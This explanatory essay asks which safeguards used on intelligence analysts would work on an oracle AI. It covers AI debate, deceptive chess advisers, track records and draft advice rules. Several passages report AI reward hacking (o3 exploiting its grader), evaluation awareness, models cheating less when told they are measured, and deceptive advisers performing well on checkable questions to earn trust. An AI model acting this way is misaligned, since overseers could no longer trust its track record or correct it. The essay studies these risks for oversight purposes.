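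Mattsson and colleagues raise more practical doubts about the proposal. They ask whether an oracle like Scientist AI could remain single and isolated, since building one would suggest that others could be built too. They also ask why such a capable system wouldn't act directly or try to change its confinement. The reply to the second question is that the Predictor would have no preference for doing so, but that depends on its training. The first question has no similar answer, because other developers might not follow the same rules.

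### Influence without a motive

Even if all these arguments succeeded, an oracle with no stake in the outcome would still influence people. The counterfactual oracles that ruined a bank had no reason to prefer one result to another, but they influenced depositors.

Removing the motive would still help. An adviser with something to hide can respond to scrutiny by behaving well on the questions people check and misleading them on others. An honest mistake doesn't change in response to checking, so investigators who find one can look for it elsewhere, and testing the model on more questions will tend to reveal more cases of it.

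Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it is determined by the evidence and the prior, and not by the effects the answer would have. An honest answer can therefore be wrong, and until somebody finds the mistake, it can do as much harm as a lie. Suppose hospital records suggest that 2% of patients have serious complications after an operation, but the records contain few people over 80, for whom the true figure is 10%. A good Predictor might notice the gap in its data and report more uncertainty. If it didn't, and 1,000 patients over 80 had the operation on its advice, about 100 of them would have serious complications, instead of the 20 that the 2% estimate implied.

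Accurate advice can also help the wrong person. Mattsson and colleagues imagine two rivals who each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. With no advice, each gets half of it on average. If an AI tells only one of them where it is, that person gets three quarters on average. If the AI tells both, each gets half again. Mattsson and colleagues also prove, in a more general model, that an AI can't always give a defender enough information to play perfectly while keeping an attacker from doing the same, unless it can treat the two differently. A Predictor with no stake in the contest would face the same limit.

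Users can also supply a goal that the AI lacks. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that somebody could ask a Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, follow its advice, report the result and ask again. Together, the person and the AI would act as an agent with the person's goal and the AI's abilities. The guardrail could block answers it recognised as harmful, but Bengio and colleagues think preventing such misuse would also require security measures and laws.

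Someone also has to choose the questions, and this is a form of selection even if every answer is complete and fair. George W. Bush's officials accumulated a lot of material on Iraq and al-Qaida partly because they kept asking for it. An oracle that answered in seconds would make this kind of selection much easier. A minister who opposes a new railway could ask fifty questions about its cost and none about the journeys it would shorten, then pass the honest answers on to her colleagues.

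## Which safeguards on human advisers would work on an AI?

A minister who asks an oracle AI only about a railway's costs may get honest answers that mislead her colleagues. An experienced official might point out what she had failed to ask. Intelligence agencies supplement experience with rules and methods meant to stop analysts from misleading leaders, and American agencies added to theirs after misjudging Iraq's weapons programs. Some of these safeguards would be easier to apply to an AI than to an analyst, but there is often little evidence that they work on analysts.

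### Written standards

Every American intelligence agency must follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. The standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence approved them again in 2015 and 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards* on the agencies' public website. Analysts must describe how good their sources are. They must separate what a source reported from their own assumptions, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. They must also consider plausible alternatives and say whether a judgement has changed since the last report.

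The directive assigns a fixed percentage range to each of seven levels of likelihood. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. It also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

Several of these rules fit the mistakes over Iraq. Analysts who described their sources properly would have had to reveal that almost all their information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one man. But another rule in the directive is to put a clear main message first. The 2007 Estimate on Iran opened with one, and hardly anybody noticed the footnote that limited its first sentence.

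It is hard to tell whether the standards make analysts' conclusions more accurate. ODNI has reviewers grade reports against them, and van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, asked whether the grading was reliable or valid. Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested reliability in *Better Together*. They had 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on the directive. Individual graders agreed poorly with one another, but averages across at least three graders were reliable. Even reliable grades may not be valid, because graders can agree that a report is well argued when its conclusion is false.

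Peter Mattis, who studies Chinese intelligence, doubts that improving analysts' methods beyond a basic level helps much. In *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* (Mattis, 2016), he argues that good data matters more than careful inference, and that no method can make a leader use the analysis. He writes that analysts had never worked harder on their methods than under Barack Obama, yet his administration still seemed to ignore the analysts on several major issues.

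Rules also need someone to enforce them. The directive forbids letting policy preferences influence a judgement, and it provides an ombuds analysts can complain to in confidence. The directive was in force in May 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair after the assessment of Venezuela.

Developers could give an oracle AI similar rules and have a second program check every answer. The program could open each cited page to confirm that it supports the claim, and flag pages that all copied the same press release. No agency has enough staff to do this for every paragraph, so this is probably the clearest case of a safeguard that would work better on an AI than on people.

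The checker would be much worse at detecting omissions, since it would have to repeat the research to find them. Training the model to satisfy the checker could also backfire, because the model might learn to produce whatever the checker rewards, as OpenAI's o3 increasingly did with its grader. And an answer that met every rule would be long, which could make readers more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

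### Comparing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the best-known structured method for analysts, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, a small part of the table might look like this:

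| Evidence | Tubes were for centrifuges | Tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium | Consistent | Consistent |
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Consistent | Consistent |
| They matched rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 | Hard to explain | Consistent |

Most analysts concentrated on the second row, which does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Setting out the evidence this way makes that easier to see.

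Experiments have found little benefit from the method. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In *Confirmation bias in complex analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), the method reduced the tendency to favour an existing belief, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

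The marks in the table may be too crude. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely under one explanation as under another, but unsurprising under either. An analyst would mark it "consistent" with both and so ignore it, although under Bayes' rule it should triple the odds of the first explanation relative to the second.

Mandel and colleagues got much better results with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the typical error by 61%. This would be easy to do with an AI. Suppose a model gives a plan a 66% chance of working when asked whether it will work, and a 44% chance of failing when asked whether it will fail. These add up to 110%, so dividing both by 1.1 gives 60% and 40%.

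A model can also fill in a table of hypotheses in seconds, but the table might have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers could test this by changing one entry and asking the model to continue from there. If the conclusion stays the same whatever the table contains, the model isn't using the table, and the table will mislead readers who take it for the model's reasoning.

### Recording dissent

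The directive tells agencies to inform readers of significant differences in judgement. They did this in the 2002 Estimate on Iraq. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a full nuclear weapons programme, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. All three dissents held up better than the majority view.

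The dissents in the Iraq Estimate made little difference to the decision. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the Estimate's five-page summary. Iraq also doesn't show that dissenters are usually right, because people look for the dissents after a majority has failed.

An experiment with AI advisers gives better evidence on how dissent affects readers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan each make 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its advice. Each AI was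 right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first answers.

The table shows what people did when most of a three-AI panel disagreed with their first answer.

| Prediction | Panel | Switched when the panel was right | Kept their answer when the panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
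| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

A single dissent made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but it also made them reject a correct one more often. Whether dissent helps people overall depends on how often the majority is wrong. Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so people had some reason to trust them more. With five AIs, people who saw a three-to-two split were no more accurate than before they read any advice.

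For an oracle AI, the equivalent of a recorded dissent would be a second answer from another model, shown next to the first so that even a busy reader sees it. The dissent has to be real, because if developers added a token objection to every answer, readers might become just as cautious without learning which answers to doubt.

### Why copies don't count as second opinions

In two of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one. On the income task, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Five AIs gave no reliable improvement over one in any task. This was probably partly because five opinions are hard to weigh, but the advisers were also less independent than they looked, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases.

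Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time, and when all three agree they will be right 93% of the time. If they are copies that always give the same answer, that answer will be right only 70% of the time, but someone who mistakes them for independent advisers will be 93% sure of it. People made the same mistake about Iraq when they took one source for several.

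Copies of one AI model can give different answers, because most models choose their words partly at random. Asking the same model ten times and taking the most common answer can therefore remove random errors, but not mistakes the model learned in training. If the model was trained on medical records that included few people over 80, a thousand copies would underestimate the risk of an operation for a patient that age.

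Models from different companies are better second opinions, but they have learned from much of the same text. Researchers can measure how much their errors overlap. If two models are each wrong on 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on 25%, the second opinion is worth very little.

Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that anyone who can run many copies of a model could create an "artificial majority" to steer people. A human adviser would have to recruit real colleagues to do this.

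### Rival teams

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outside experts challenge the intelligence agencies' estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, using the same secret evidence the agencies had. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best known panel, Team B, whose members already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. They accused the analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

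Many critics think Team B was more wrong than the analysts it challenged. In *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), the arms-control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn pointed out that Team B had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. Team B also suggested, despite finding no evidence, that the Soviet Union might have deployed a new system for detecting submarines. A later CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates had also overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing in the wrong direction by wanting higher estimates.

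The charge is well supported for the weapons that people could later count. It is harder to judge for Soviet intentions, which were Team B's main subject, and Pipes continued to defend the team's criticism of the analysts' assumptions. But the exercise was flawed regardless of who was right. Bush brought in a panel that thought the estimate too mild and none that thought it too alarming, so a reader who took both the estimate and the panel's report seriously could only become more alarmed.

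With AI, a user can easily add the missing team by asking one model to argue that an estimate is too high and another to argue that it is too low. Deciding between them is harder, because the user has less information than either model.

### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two equally capable models defend opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

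Suppose a judge must decide whether a bank is solvent. The first model values the bank's loans at £10 billion. The second responds that £3 billion of that is a loan to a company that has stopped paying. The judge can then check that one loan instead of auditing the whole bank. Hiding the bad loan doesn't help the first model if the second will find it.

Debate has done best where the debaters can read something that the judge can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that only the debaters had seen. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Later studies without a hidden text found less consistent benefits, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026).

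Carro and colleagues tested debate on unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life", and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one of the two statements.

| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
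|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvement among people was unlikely to be chance, but with only about 90 judges, their 58% accuracy is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve.

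The single adviser was also a much worse source than an ordinary AI model, because it had to defend the false statement as often as the true one. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right statement 93% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who believed its answers would have done far better than the people who judged the debates. Debate is therefore useful mainly when the reader has good reason not to trust the models.

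Among the AI judges in the table, the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically reliable, but the change for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Weak AI judges matter because companies can't pay people to judge the millions of debates they might use in training. The evidence on them is mixed, since the title of another paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), states the opposite result. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge made models more accurate at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

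Several judges did better than one, provided they were different. Among people, a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. When panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models discussed the debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be chance. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge that was right switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, and a lone judge that was wrong did so 18% of the time. In mixed panels these figures were reversed. However, the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, so a judge that kept its answer may have been following instructions.

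A debate can also go wrong in ways that no judge would notice. A dishonest debater may build an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Two copies of the same model will tend to overlook the same facts, and if neither knows about the bad loan, the judge won't hear of it.

### Deceptive advisers in chess

Chess offers a way to study advisers who are far better than the people they advise. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an AI adviser designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have. Both kinds play much better than anyone else in the game, and the deceptive one has to suggest moves that look good but fail later.

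In the simplest version of the problem, a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the adviser knows which. Without advice, the player has a 10% chance of finding it. If the adviser has a 15% chance of being honest and otherwise names an empty door, following the advice raises the player's chance to 15%. It can therefore make sense to follow an adviser who is probably lying. Miller and colleagues wanted to find how probable it must be that a chess adviser is friendly before a player should listen. A threshold of 40% would be worse for oracle AI than one of 20%, because people would need more confidence that the AI was friendly before following its advice.

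They expected even the friendly adviser to have difficulty. The best move can look strange to a weaker player, who may take it for sabotage, so a friendly adviser might have to suggest a weaker move that the player can understand. A player who only follows advice that makes sense to them would then miss the better move, and a chess program could measure the difference by scoring both moves.

Miller and colleagues ran no experiments, and there seems to have been little follow-up. LessWrong users played a few games in 2023 after Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a version in which two of three human experts lie to a weaker player, but they played too few to show how often the player should listen. Miller and colleagues also proposed letting the friendly and deceptive advisers debate. This would be a harder test than most debate experiments, because one side would be planning several moves ahead to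 make the judge lose.

### Keeping score

Someone who can't judge an adviser's reasoning can check how often the adviser has been right, and this record does predict future accuracy. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, researchers picked out the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that these forecasters stayed well ahead of the others in later years.

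Readers can also use scores to correct an adviser's stated confidence. If an analyst's 70% forecasts come true 85% of the time, a reader can treat the analyst's 70% as 85%. This is easier with an AI, since researchers can collect thousands of its forecasts in a day, while an analyst may need years to produce a few hundred.

But the tournament questions had clear answers, usually within a year. A president may want to know whether a treaty will make war less likely over thirty years, or what would have happened without it. Suppose an oracle answers 900 questions that people can check within a year and gets 95% right. It also answers 100 that nobody can check for decades and gets 60% right. Its published record will be 95%, and readers will rely on that figure most for the questions they can't check, where its accuracy is only 60%.

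There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Developers can train a model for accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, and training on approval for other questions favours agreeable answers. A deceptive adviser would also have a reason to answer checkable questions well, so that people trust its other answers.

Researchers can narrow the gap by asking questions that seem uncheckable but whose answers they already know. For example, they could train a model only on text written up to 1990 and ask it about the next thirty years. This would test the model's long-range forecasts, but not its answers about what would have happened if events had gone differently, because those can never be checked.

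### When the model knows it is being tested

A track record is also less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

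A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had affected their behaviour, and reported them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company revealed almost nothing about how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

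A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured their behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, and the older Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

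This could make a model's track record unreliable. Suppose a model misleads users in 20% of the conversations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, researchers will find misleading answers in under 2% of them, and will underestimate the real rate more than tenfold however many tests they run. The gap would be smaller if the model also mistook most real conversations for tests, because it would then mislead users less often in those too.

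Intelligence analysts know that reviewers grade their work, but this matters less because the reviewers grade real reports. Developers could likewise score a random sample of a model's real answers some time after users had received them, so the model couldn't detect which answers would be scored. Developers would need users' permission to read their conversations, and the method would work only for answers that somebody could eventually check.

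### Challenging the question

None of these safeguards helps the minister who asked only about the railway's costs, but one proposed by the research organisation Forethought might. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (Forethought, 2026), an exploratory note based on a couple of days' work, contains draft instructions for an AI to question how a user has framed an important decision. Under these instructions, the AI should suggest options the user hasn't considered, mention biases that could affect anyone in that position, and ask whether the user should be deciding quickly or alone.

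In one example, the head of an AI company asks an AI whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying behaviour. Rivals are rumoured not to be pausing. Forethought wants the AI to point out that the rumour may be wrong and that a pause could last 90 days rather than indefinitely, and to ask what evidence would ever persuade the user to pause. The note reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly gave detailed strategic analysis instead and rarely questioned the process.

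An AI that challenges the questions it is asked is close to what Willmoore Kendall wanted from intelligence analysts. The objection is that this gives the adviser more influence. An AI that only answers questions can select facts, but one that challenges them can also select which options people consider and which of their own motives they doubt.

In another of Forethought's examples, a senator's aide asks a model which health bills have a good chance of passing and would be popular at home. The ideal answer recommends some, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither condition but could do a lot of good. The aide can easily ignore the suggestion. But if aides to all 100 senators consulted the same model, they would all hear about the same bill, and it might rise up the Senate's agenda because of a choice the model's developers made.

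Forethought recognises that such remarks could look like an agenda. The main protection it proposes is that the AI should say when it is raising something the user didn't ask about. That helps with a bill the aide can see on the list, but less when the user can't tell which other considerations the AI could have raised.

The note also suggests that the AI hold back if the user would find a challenge preachy or frustrating, and that it consider whether the user would thank it for the challenge, now or later. An AI that followed this advice might challenge people who enjoy it but not stubborn people, who probably need it more. Training on approval already pushes models in that direction.

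Some challenges increase the user's dependence on the AI much less than others. Asking "Have you asked your board?" sends the user to people who can disagree with the model and give the user independent reasons to refuse its advice. Asking "Have you considered a 90-day pause?" adds an option that the model chose. The second question may be more useful, but it needs more scrutiny. Developers could check for a slant by giving the model the same dilemma many times, with half of the simulated users leaning towards a pause and half against, and counting how often it challenges each side.
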